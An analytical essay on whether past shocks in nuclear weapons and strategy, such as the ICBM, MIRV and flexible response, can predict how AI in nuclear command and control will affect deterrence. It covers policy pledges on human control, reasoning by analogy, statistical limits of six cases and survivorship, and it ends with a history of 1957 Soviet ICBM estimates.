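# Can past changes in nuclear weapons and strategy predict how AI will affect deterrence?

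## Nuclear deterrence, past technology shocks and AI in nuclear systems

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading another state from attacking by threatening it with nuclear retaliation. The attacker holds back if it believes that the other side can retaliate and probably would, so that it expects to lose more than it could gain. Since the early 1950s, new missiles, defences and war plans have changed what each nuclear power could threaten. Analysts often look to those changes for guidance on how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect deterrence.

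To retaliate, a state needs a second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back with devastating force. Even a large arsenal does not provide this if an enemy could destroy all of it in its silos and hangars. This is why nuclear powers put missiles in submarines or drive them around on trucks, and why strategists pay so much attention to counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their control systems rather than its cities.

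Strategic stability exists when no nuclear-armed rival feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. The political scientist Michael Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that war can still happen under these conditions, but only if someone deliberately chooses it.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are in a crisis, and A's leaders fear that B is about to fire. If A waits and B attacks, A suffers a loss of 100 units. If A strikes first, its loss depends on what B's surviving weapons can do. Say B has submarines that A cannot find, so this loss is 95. Striking first then reduces A's expected loss only if its leaders are more than 95% sure that B will attack. But if A can destroy nearly all of B's weapons, the loss from striking first falls to 20, and a certainty of just over 20% is enough. B's leaders can make the same calculation, and they know that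 A's leaders can, which gives them a reason to fire before A does. Neither side wanted a war, and this kind of unintended movement towards nuclear use is called inadvertent escalation.

The numbers are made up and leave out most of what real leaders care about, but they illustrate two different ways a new technology can do harm. It can reduce the loss a first striker expects, or it can make one side more confident, rightly or wrongly, that an attack is on its way.

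### Six technology shocks

A technology shock is the introduction of a new nuclear delivery system or strategy. Analysts treat it as an event and compare the years before with the years after. (A delivery system is the vehicle that carries a warhead to its target, such as a bomber or a missile.) Six of them make up the record:

- battlefield nuclear weapons, short-range arms meant for use against troops;
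- the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile that reaches another continent in about half an hour, where a bomber needs hours;
- submarine-launched missiles, which an enemy has great trouble finding;
- missile defence, interceptors that shoot down incoming warheads;
- MIRV, short for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles: several warheads on one missile, each with its own target;
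- the American move from massive retaliation, the threat to answer even a non-nuclear attack with an enormous nuclear blow, to flexible response, which gave the president a range of smaller options.

The six differ in kind. Missile defence does not deliver warheads, and flexible response is a change of nuclear posture (a state's mix of nuclear forces, plans and launch authority) that is not tied to a single technology. Some also have opposite effects. Submarines raise the losses a first striker should expect. MIRV lowers them because one missile can threaten several silos, and missile defence may lower them too by intercepting the surviving retaliatory missiles. The ICBM's main effect was to leave leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning was real. Averaging the six into a single "effect of a technology shock" would hide most of these differences.

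### Four uses of AI

These systems mostly belong to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to retired lieutenant general Jack Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), and many ordinary military networks feed into them. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the field's "always/never" rule for NC3 as a whole, which is that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise. Measures that help meet one of these demands can easily hurt the other.

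In early warning, an algorithm would search satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch. Horowitz argues that faster detection could restore some of the decision time that leaders lost to fast missiles, and so ease the pressure to decide hastily. But there have been too few real nuclear attacks to learn from, so engineers would have to train the system on simulated ones. An adversary might also feed it false signals, and a military that trusted it might cut the number of officers on watch. In the example above, a good warning system makes A's estimate of B's intentions more accurate, but a bad one can mistakenly push that estimate over the threshold.

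Finding enemy forces is largely ordinary intelligence work, and much of it happens outside NC3. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers, and seabed sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. Software could then merge the data into a nearly live picture. Shanahan thinks widespread use of AI for such tracking would be especially destabilising, because a state that doubts it could retaliate after a first strike has more reason to use its weapons early. Horowitz is less sure the tracking will work. A launcher moves after a drone spots it and before a warhead arrives, and small underwater vehicles have little power and struggle to communicate through water. These limits come from batteries and physics as much as from algorithms, so better AI alone would not remove them.

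AI can also advise commanders by summarising intelligence, sorting targets or drafting options. The worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know an AI system has shaped what they see. For example, an analyst might use a language model to scope a problem and put the result into an assessment, and nobody mentions the model by the time the assessment informs a nuclear plan. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), fears that officers under pressure will choose from the options a machine gives them and miss other responses. This use is hard to regulate because a human still formally makes every decision.

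In automated launch, a system fires weapons, or passes on the authority to fire them, without a fresh decision by the national leadership. Most accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system describe something like this. A state might want automated launch because it makes it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation by killing the state's leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, found some evidence that automation can make nuclear threats more credible. But leaders generally dislike limiting their own choices, and a machine that needs no order can also fire by mistake.

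Uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons are a similar case. Russia has spoken of one, the Poseidon underwater drone, though Horowitz reports a dispute over whether it exists. The United States planned its B-21 bomber with a crew, and the general in charge of the bomber force said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions. Horowitz attributes the difference to how confident states are in their second strike. Those that trust it have little reason to gamble on AI, while those that feel vulnerable (he mentions North Korea and Pakistan) may find automation more tempting. If he is right, AI's effect on stability depends partly on how stable the situation already was.

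### What machine learning changes

Hays traces American computerised air defence and missile warning to projects of the 1950s, and Horowitz dates the automation of many parts of the nuclear infrastructure to the 1960s. Those systems follow rules that people wrote. A simplified rule for a warning satellite might be to report a launch if a heat source above a missile field stays brighter than a set level for a set time. An engineer can read the rule, work out what it will do with any given input and change it after a false alarm. Such a rule can fail when something happens that its author did not foresee, such as a bright reflection in the wrong place.

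Instead of writing the rule, engineers using machine learning give a program many examples, here simulated launches and harmless events, and the program adjusts itself until it sorts them well. It then classifies new data by resemblance to those examples, usually with a stated degree of confidence. This lets it detect patterns that no engineer could have spelled out. But engineers can't tell from reading the program what it will do with an unfamiliar input, and it may give a wrong answer with high confidence. Testing helps only as far as the tests resemble a real nuclear missile attack, which nobody has seen.

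The difference between rule-based and AI systems is easy to overstate. Written rules also fail in surprising ways when thousands of them interact, and operators can over-trust either kind of system. But sixty years of experience with automated warning is less reassuring if AI systems fail differently from older ones.

### Where integration stands in late 2026

The United States made its main public commitment in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy that promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who was the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge later that year. His fellow guest Chris McGuire, who had worked on nuclear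 arms control at the State Department, first suggested such a pledge at the White House in 2021 and remembers that Pentagon officials found the idea odd.

China took longer, but on 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording is the White House's, and the Chinese summary echoed it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). Vaddi would not call this an agreement, only the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting, but he still counts it as a win. The Lima statement is also narrower than the American pledge, because it covers only the decision itself, while "informing" a decision includes warning and advice.

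McGuire thinks people often misread both. He says the policy was never to ban AI throughout NC3, and that such a ban would be a mistake because AI will be very useful in early warning and detection. But he says the president must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons.

American law also favours human control of nuclear launches, though weakly. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle that a human being must act to carry out a launch order. Hays, who quotes the text, describes it as a statement of policy. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a firmer measure, a draft of the 2027 act that would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator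 Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill, as Xiaodon Liang reports in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). As of mid-November, Congress had yet to negotiate and pass the final act, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

Talks with China resumed in the autumn. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two had agreed to launch no major military operation without human involvement, according to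 The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This commitment is broader than the Lima sentence and much vaguer. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would work.

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no deadline or format for the dialogue, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*, and the declaration does not mention AI.

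Militaries' actual use of AI in nuclear systems is harder to establish. In June 2026 the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They wrote in War on the Rocks (2026) that some work continued, for example on NC3 cybersecurity, but that the department gave higher priority to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Shanahan had written in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought it was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems. A year later, Kimball described the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as "racing" to bring AI into nuclear command and control.

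Kimball's essay calls for restraint and names no particular nuclear system, so it is weak evidence of a race. Shanahan's "no evidence" also seems too strong. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command that runs US nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that he saw opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", with humans keeping authority. The best reading is probably that the United States intends to use AI to support nuclear decisions, has not hurried, and has ruled out letting AI make the launch decision. There is very little public evidence about China and Russia beyond their leaders' statements.

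### The question

AI is at such an early stage in nuclear systems that Horowitz doubts anyone can make even a weak empirical claim about its effect on stability. He finds respectable arguments on both sides of whether it will do harm. So he and others turn to the past. He expects soldiers to trust AI too much at first, then too little, and finally about the right amount. He supports this idea with older cases, such as the Union generals in the American Civil War who distrusted repeating rifles. Others draw directly on nuclear history. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats the maturity of nuclear policy as "a satisfactory template" for controlling military AI.

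People who doubt that the record of the six shocks shows what AI will do to deterrence may mean that AI's effects are more uncertain than those of past shocks. In that case, the record still gives a range of outcomes, and the sensible response is to widen it. Or they may mean that AI's effects are different in kind, so that the outcome could be unlike any in the missile age. Widening the range would not be enough then, and it might give false comfort.

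## What would make past shocks a valid guide

Predicting the effects of AI from those of the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is an argument by analogy. The past shock is the source case, which people know something about, and AI in nuclear systems is the target case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of such an argument: the source resembles the target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too. For example, one could argue that ICBMs and AI are both new, fast and attractive to armed forces, and that ICBMs made crises more dangerous, so AI will too.

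That is a poor argument even if every premise is true. The textbook remedy of adding up the likenesses and subtracting the differences doesn't fix it. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same colour tend to live in groups, but this is no reason to think that lines of equal length do, because the shared logical rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

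A similarity between two cases can even count against the conclusion drawn from an analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and so less like Antarctica than it is now, but it was a better candidate for life then, because cold hinders life. Similarly, the ICBM's speed left leaders less time to decide. AI is also fast, but Horowitz hopes that quicker detection in early warning would give them back some of that time. For that use of AI, the shared speed is a reason to expect the opposite effect from the ICBM's.

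### What has to carry over

The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the horizontal relations in an analogy, which are the similarities between the source and the target, from the vertical relations, which connect features within one case, usually as cause and effect. In 1966 she proposed that an analogy supports a conclusion only if a causal connection links the known similarities to the predicted feature and the target is not known to lack anything essential to that connection. Physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. That analogy failed by her standard when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

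According to the encyclopedia, both conditions are on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. His guess was a good one, even though he had only a list of twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory and no causal explanation linking them to points. Whether a difference is essential also depends on the conclusion being drawn. Andrew Fishberg, in a chapter of *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025), observes that algorithms lack isotopic signatures and that anyone can copy software instantly. Those differences are a serious obstacle to modelling AI inspections on nuclear ones, but they have no bearing on whether an officer with four minutes to decide will put too much trust in a warning.

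Paul Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, restates a looser pair of conditions. First, there must be a clear account of how the known features connect to the predicted one in the source case, and this connection may be statistical or functional as well as causal. Second, there must be no known obstacle to the same connection in the target case. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Under Bartha's approach, one assesses this guess by looking for any step in the proof about rectangles that fails in three dimensions, regardless of how much a box looks like a rectangle.

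The same method works, at least roughly, on the ICBM. The missile arrives in half an hour, and detecting and confirming it uses up part of that time. If the leader waits, bombers and missiles in known places may be destroyed. So the military prepares to launch on warning, which makes a false alarm much more dangerous. The ICBM's effect therefore depends on short warning, vulnerable forces and plans to launch on warning. Software that finds an enemy's mobile launchers makes forces vulnerable without changing the flight time, so part of that effect should carry over, though MIRV is probably a closer comparison. A language model that drafts options for a commander neither makes forces vulnerable nor changes the flight time, so the ICBM is a poor guide to its effects, whatever else they have in common.

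The result is a claim that faster weapons make leaders hastier when their own forces are vulnerable. Political scientists would call this a contingent generalization, because it holds only under stated conditions. *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* (Bennett, 2022) covers the steps from individual cases to such claims. For AI, this kind of claim is more useful than "technology shocks are destabilising" because it identifies conditions analysts can look for.

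The philosopher John Norton doubts that general criteria help. He thinks each good analogy depends on some local fact that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred mountains, which was justified because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists but objects that an analogy is often supposed to establish the fact it depends on. This seems true of deterrence. If we already knew that nuclear states always adapt to a new technology in time, we wouldn't need the example of the ICBM to infer that they will adapt to AI.

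The historian Francis Gavin (2020) raises a worse problem with the nuclear case in *How Dangerous?*, arguing that nobody really knows why there has never been a thermonuclear war. Deterrence may have prevented one. But the Soviet Union was in ruins after 1945 and the United States did not want territory, so they might not have fought anyway, and conquest has since stopped being worthwhile for reasons that have little to do with the bomb. If he is right, it isn't clear which features an age of AI would have to share with the missile age for the peace to continue.

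This objection weakens some inferences more than others. Analysts understand quite well how a shorter flight time cuts decision time, but much less well how a new weapon leads to war or peace. So past shocks are a better guide to AI's more immediate effects, such as hurried procedures or a rush to hide forces, than to whether it will cause a nuclear war.

### Correcting for known differences

Researchers who run trials have a related worry about external validity, which is whether an effect found in one population will appear in another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) formalizes this problem. Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and mark where the two populations may differ. Their rules then determine, before anyone looks at data, whether the effect carries over and what researchers would have to measure in each population to work it out.

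In the simplest case, the correction is to reweight past cases to match today's mix. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shock raises the rate of serious crises by 40% between rivals with vulnerable forces and has no effect between rivals with secure ones. If half of the rival pairs in the past had vulnerable forces, the average rise was 20%. If only a quarter do today, and the effect on each kind of pair is the same, the estimate for a similar shock now is 10%.

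Nuclear history fits this method badly. Pearl and Bareinboim start from experiments in the source population, but ICBMs were never randomly assigned to states. Analysts also need to know where the source and target differ, which leads to what the philosopher Daniel Steel called the extrapolator's circle. To justify applying an effect to the target, they have to know a lot about how the target works, and with enough of that knowledge they no longer need the source. Donal Khosrowi has since generalised this into an "extrapolator's bind", in which knowledge about the target must support the evidence from the source without making it unnecessary.

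For AI, this problem can be partly avoided because some of the steps by which it would affect deterrence are observable in peacetime. A military can measure how many minutes a new warning system saves, or how often officers overrule it in exercises. It can't observe how a president would behave with eight minutes left and a machine reporting 97% confidence. Past cases offer some evidence to help fill this gap, since leaders have faced short deadlines and doubtful warnings before.

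Using past shocks as a guide first requires deciding which past cases AI belongs with. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, discusses the general difficulty that the same event falls into many classes, and its probability depends on which one people use. AI in early warning is a technology shock, the latest step in seventy years of automating air defence and missile warning, and, if it alters who decides, a change in nuclear posture. Hájek thinks that one version of the problem dissolves if people treat all probabilities as conditional, but he concedes that the practical question of which class to reason from remains. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical tools can shrink the problem for people who make thousands of predictions at once. Those tools can't solve it for an individual case, such as AI's arrival in nuclear systems.

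### Six shocks and no nuclear war

Even without these difficulties, the six technology shocks would be weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war is low. Suppose each shock has the same chance p of leading to nuclear war, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all six without one is then (1 − p)^6, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only values of p above 39%. Even with a risk as high as 20% per shock, all six would pass without nuclear war about a quarter of the time.

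Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of a bound. It treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start, then updates on the evidence. After n cases with no event, the chance of one next time is 1/(n + 2), so six shocks with no event give 1/8, or 12.5%. But much of that 12.5% comes from the starting assumption, which implies a 50% chance before the first shock, a figure hardly anybody would have believed.

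It may seem that counting years would help, as there have been many more of them. The cryptographer Martin Hellman describes the first 66 years of nuclear deterrence as 66 coin tosses that all came up tails. The same calculation then gives an upper bound of about 4.4% a year. But 66 years divided among six shocks is 11 years each, and a risk of 4.4% a year over 11 years comes to 39%. It's the same bound. Slicing one history more finely gives more tosses and no more information. (Laplace's rule does move a little, to 14% for the next 11 years, because the starting assumption is now about years.)

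Suppose each past case counts only half, either because AI shares only some of the relevant features or because the cases overlap. The six cases then count as three, the upper bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 63%, and Laplace's rule gives 20%. The weight is illustrative, but some discount is surely right, and even a modest one leaves the record compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

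The world's survival of the ICBM is very weak statistical evidence that it will get through AI. This doesn't mean the risk is 63% or 39%. Any confidence that the world will get through AI must come from people's understanding of how deterrence works, and Gavin's doubts apply to that understanding.

### A seventh shock

Serious crises are more common than nuclear wars, so analysts have more of them to count. Suppose each shock multiplies the yearly number of serious crises by some factor. Factors are easier to average as logarithms, where 0 means no change and 0.1 means a rise of about 10%. In an invented example, the six past shocks have an average log effect of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4. About two thirds of shocks would then multiply the number of crises by between 0.74 and 1.65.

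A prediction for the seventh shock is uncertain for two reasons. Shocks differ from one another, which contributes a variance of 0.4², or 0.16, and the average is estimated from only six cases, which adds 0.16/6, or about 0.03. The square root of the total is a standard deviation of 0.43, which determines the width of the predictive interval, the range in which the next case should fall.

Suppose AI is the seventh shock and differs more from the first six than they differ from each other. One way to represent this is to add a spread of 0.8. The squares of the spreads add, so the total spread is the square root of 0.43² + 0.8², or 0.91.

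| Illustrative figures | Ordinary seventh shock | AI, with extra spread |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the log effect | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Median multiplier | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 95% predictive interval | 0.47 to 2.6 | 0.19 to 6.6 |
| Chance that crises at least halve | 3% | 19% |
| Chance that crises at least double | 8% | 26% |
| Expected multiplier | 1.21 | 1.67 |

The median doesn't change, since the extra spread doesn't assume that AI will be worse than a missile. But the expected number of crises rises by more than a third, because a multiplier can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. If AI cuts crises to a fifth, there are 80% fewer of them, and if it multiplies them by five, there are 400% more.

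In this example, uncertainty about AI makes it much more likely that crises halve, but it also raises the expected multiplier. To bring that multiplier back down to 1.21, AI's median effect would have to be a 20% fall in crises. The chance that AI will help is therefore not a reason to stop worrying. Nor does the uncertainty justify discarding the historical record, which is still the basis for the centre of the estimate and part of its width.

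The calculation has two weak points. First, the exact increase depends on assuming a bell curve on a log scale, which gives real weight to very large multipliers. Someone who thinks crises can't rise more than threefold would get a smaller increase. Second, the 0.8 is a judgement about how unlike the past AI is. Nothing in the historical record supplies it, so any argument over it has to be about AI's actual features.

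This analysis covers only the claim that AI's effects are more uncertain than those of past shocks. If they are different in kind, the multiplier may not measure the right thing. For example, a warning system could fail when no crisis is under way, and a count of crises would miss that danger whatever value is chosen for the spread.

### Few cases, and not separate ones

The crisis example took the spread of 0.4 as known. If that figure were estimated from six cases, the true value could easily lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.98, a range that includes the 0.91 assumed for AI. So six cases can't establish that past shocks were more predictable than AI will be, and people who call AI uniquely uncertain may be underrating how uncertain the missile looked in 1957.

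Expert opinion hasn't filled the gap. In *Framing the Questions*, James Scouras reviews a 2005 survey in which Senator Richard Lugar's office asked for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 replies ranged from 0 to 100%, with a mean of 29% and a standard deviation of about 26 points. Scouras suspects that the spread reflects both poor survey design and real ignorance. No such attack came in those ten years, but as with the shocks, that does little to show which answers were good. Gavin is harsher about the field's forecasts. As early as 1947, many people thought a nuclear third world war was all but inevitable, and later experts expected the bomb to spread to dozens of states and terrorists to use one on American soil.

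The six cases also influenced one another. Engineers developed MIRV partly to overwhelm missile defences, and flexible response was in part an answer to Soviet missiles that could reach American cities. The same two governments dealt with most of the cases. Under a standard formula, n cases with a correlation of r between each pair count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With six cases and a correlation of only 0.2, this gives three, so even mild dependence is enough to produce the discount of one half in the war example. Dependence matters less in the crisis example. Counting six shocks as three raises the spread of the prediction only from 0.43 to 0.46, because most of the spread comes from real differences between shocks.

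Learning is harder to model. Leaders who had been through one shock built procedures that were still in place for the next. If those procedures are why later shocks did less harm, the average of all six overstates the harm to expect from AI, the seventh. But the procedures depend on a person who reads a warning and has reason to doubt it, and AI could change that.

### Survivorship

The record that strategists study contains no nuclear war since 1945. But if the ICBM had led to the end of civilisation, nobody would be writing papers on how it affected deterrence. This raises the question of whether the absence of nuclear war is evidence of how new weapons affect deterrence.

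Some philosophers and scientists have argued that the past is not a valid guide to the risk of the worst catastrophes. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, pointed out that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. If intelligent life takes billions of years to appear, then observers will look back on billions of safe years even if disasters sterilise most planets early. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom named the unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow". In their example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Humanity therefore survives an eruption in 5% of periods, and 50% of periods have no eruption. Survivors see an eruption in 1 period out of 11, so they underestimate the true rate by a factor of 5.5. *Evolutionary Catastrophes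 and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) has an early version of this argument, with an "anthropic overconfidence parameter" to measure the bias.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation takes survival as given but leaves out the evidence that survival itself provides about the risk. Suppose there have been 110 periods with 10 eruptions, none of them fatal. If the true chance of an eruption were one half per period, humanity would survive all 110 periods about 3 times in 10^29. If it were 1 in 11, humanity would survive about once in 12,000 tries. Survival is so much more likely at the lower rate that this cancels the correction, and the best estimate is still the observed 1 in 11.

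Thomas also imagines a Martian who faces no such danger and studies Earth from a distance. Unlike an Earthling, she could have seen Earth die, but their evidence is otherwise the same, so they should reach the same estimate. This argument is persuasive, though it relies on a disputed view about how to reason from facts about who one is, which Thomas expects to be controversial.

The original worry about survivorship is weaker still for nuclear war. A contributor to the forum discussion *Nuclear war anthropics* notes that there are outcomes between "no nuclear war" and "humanity extinct". The superpowers could have destroyed each other in 1962 and left people alive in many other places, and historians there would know about it. Analysts could therefore have found a nuclear war in the record, so its absence is evidence, though from only six cases. The bias has probably grown with the arsenals.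 *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats survivorship in data on wars as negligible before 1960 and a considerably larger problem since, and most of the six shocks came after 1960.

Survivorship matters more for how people interpret near misses. According to Weiner (2023), the usual accounts of accidents and false alarms suggest that deterrence "fails safe" because people stay calm, safeguards work, and leaders choose not to launch. The alternative, which Weiner credits to Benoît Pelopidas, is that the world was lucky. Suppose there have been ten near misses, an invented number. If each had a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, all ten would pass safely 90% of the time. If each had a 10% chance, they would do so 35% of the time. Ten safe outcomes are therefore less than three times as likely under the reassuring reading as under the alternative.

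Hellman suggests learning more from the record by looking at how close past crises came to nuclear war. A near miss is less reassuring than a crisis that never came close. But people involved in the same crisis can disagree about how close it came. John F. Kennedy thought the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put them at up to one in a hundred. Neither knew that a Soviet submarine had come close to launching a nuclear torpedo, and Scouras thinks one could still argue for either figure.

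The two readings have different consequences for AI. Someone who credits the safeguards may conclude that new software only has to meet the old specifications. But if the outcome depended on chance or on one stubborn officer, those specifications omit the factors that decided it. *The unbearable lightness of luck*, an article by Pelopidas, treats overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons as a danger in itself.

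### How researchers use the nuclear analogy

Most people who compare AI with nuclear weapons are not trying to predict AI's effect on deterrence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) systematically reviews 43 English-language works that explicitly draw on the nuclear domain and whose main purpose is to inform AI governance. It excludes works that mention the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that make no recommendations, and works arguing that existing agreements or law should expand to cover particular uses of AI, such as military decision support. The last exclusion removes some of the work closest to NC3.

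Writers who compare AI with nuclear technology choose different comparisons. Some study the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test, or the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. Others draw on arms races and deterrence, or ask whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A newer group looks at how governments regulate nuclear power stations. These writers generally agree that both technologies could do great harm, have military and civilian uses, and matter strategically. They also generally agree on the main differences: AI is software, private companies lead its development, it moves faster, and there is no shared alarm like the one after Hiroshima.

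Hatz mainly finds that several uses of the analogy remain valid despite these differences. One is to supply concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Stafford and colleagues combined the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race. They found that investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging people to deploy immature systems sooner, which is also a plausible worry about AI in early warning. Another use is to warn. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to lock in American dominance, so an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead will probably fail. Finally, bold proposals for AI are easier to discuss because statesmen once seriously discussed international control of atomic energy.

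The case for the first and last of these seems sound, since neither borrowing a concept nor taking a proposal seriously commits anyone to a forecast. The cautionary use needs more support than Hatz acknowledges. The Baruch lesson applies to AI only if rivals will resent a locked-in lead for the same reason the Soviet Union did. That is a plausible causal claim, of the kind Hesse and Bartha had in mind. Hatz also describes how authors use the analogy but does not check whether the lessons they drew turned out to be right. She repeats warnings from the literature that history has no control group and that there has been only one nuclear age.

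The comparisons in Hatz's sample moved over time from the scientists of the 1940s towards later treaties and inspections, and she suggests that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it. This is less of a problem for deterrence than for AI governance in general. Silos, submarines and flight times have changed little since the 1970s, and AI will mostly change the software between the weapons and the people who command them.

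## Case histories: six changes in nuclear weapons and strategy

The Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on 4 October. American officials then had to judge how soon the Soviets would have many ICBMs, and whether American bombers could survive an ICBM attack. The US government has since declassified many of their estimates, which show how uncertain officials were about the ICBM at the time.

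### Four launches and a forecast

That December the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the intelligence branches of the armed services and the State Department made a joint forecast, *The Soviet ICBM Program* (CIA, 1957). They had detected four launches from a new Soviet test range, two of which had carried satellites. They expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. Before that autumn's review they had expected the first missiles in 1960 or 1961, according to a briefing in the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957).

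The agencies disagreed even about what they had seen. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy thought the two launches without satellites had been rehearsals for Sputnik, and that the real missile tests hadn't started. The Army's intelligence chief expected a smaller missile that could reach the most distant American targets only from the far north-east of Siberia. The majority guessed that half the missiles would fail and that half of the rest would land within five nautical miles of their targets.

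A bomber force's chances depended heavily on guesses like these, and nobody in Washington knew the accuracy of the Soviet missile to within a factor of two. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that a missile landing within five nautical miles of an air base destroys the bombers parked there. If half the missiles work and the typical miss is five miles, half of the working missiles land close enough. Each missile then has a one in four chance of destroying the bombers, and an attacker needs eight per base to be 90% sure. If the typical miss is 2.5 miles and misses follow a bell curve, about 94% of working missiles land close enough, and four per base are enough. Against 40 bases, the attacker would need 160 missiles instead of 320.

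It was clear that the missile would arrive in about half an hour and that no defence could stop it, but not how many the Soviets would build, how well they would work or what Soviet leaders wanted them for.

### Bombers on the ground

At the time, the American deterrent consisted mainly of the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC). Most commentators thought that two nuclear powers would automatically deter each other, like J. Robert Oppenheimer's two scorpions in a bottle. Albert Wohlstetter disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He was an analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. His paper became famous when *Foreign Affairs* published a version in January 1959.

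Wohlstetter argued that the size of a force matters less than how much of it would survive an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that these bombers would not deter an attack, because each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving one, even if they were kept at separate sites in shelters strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater.

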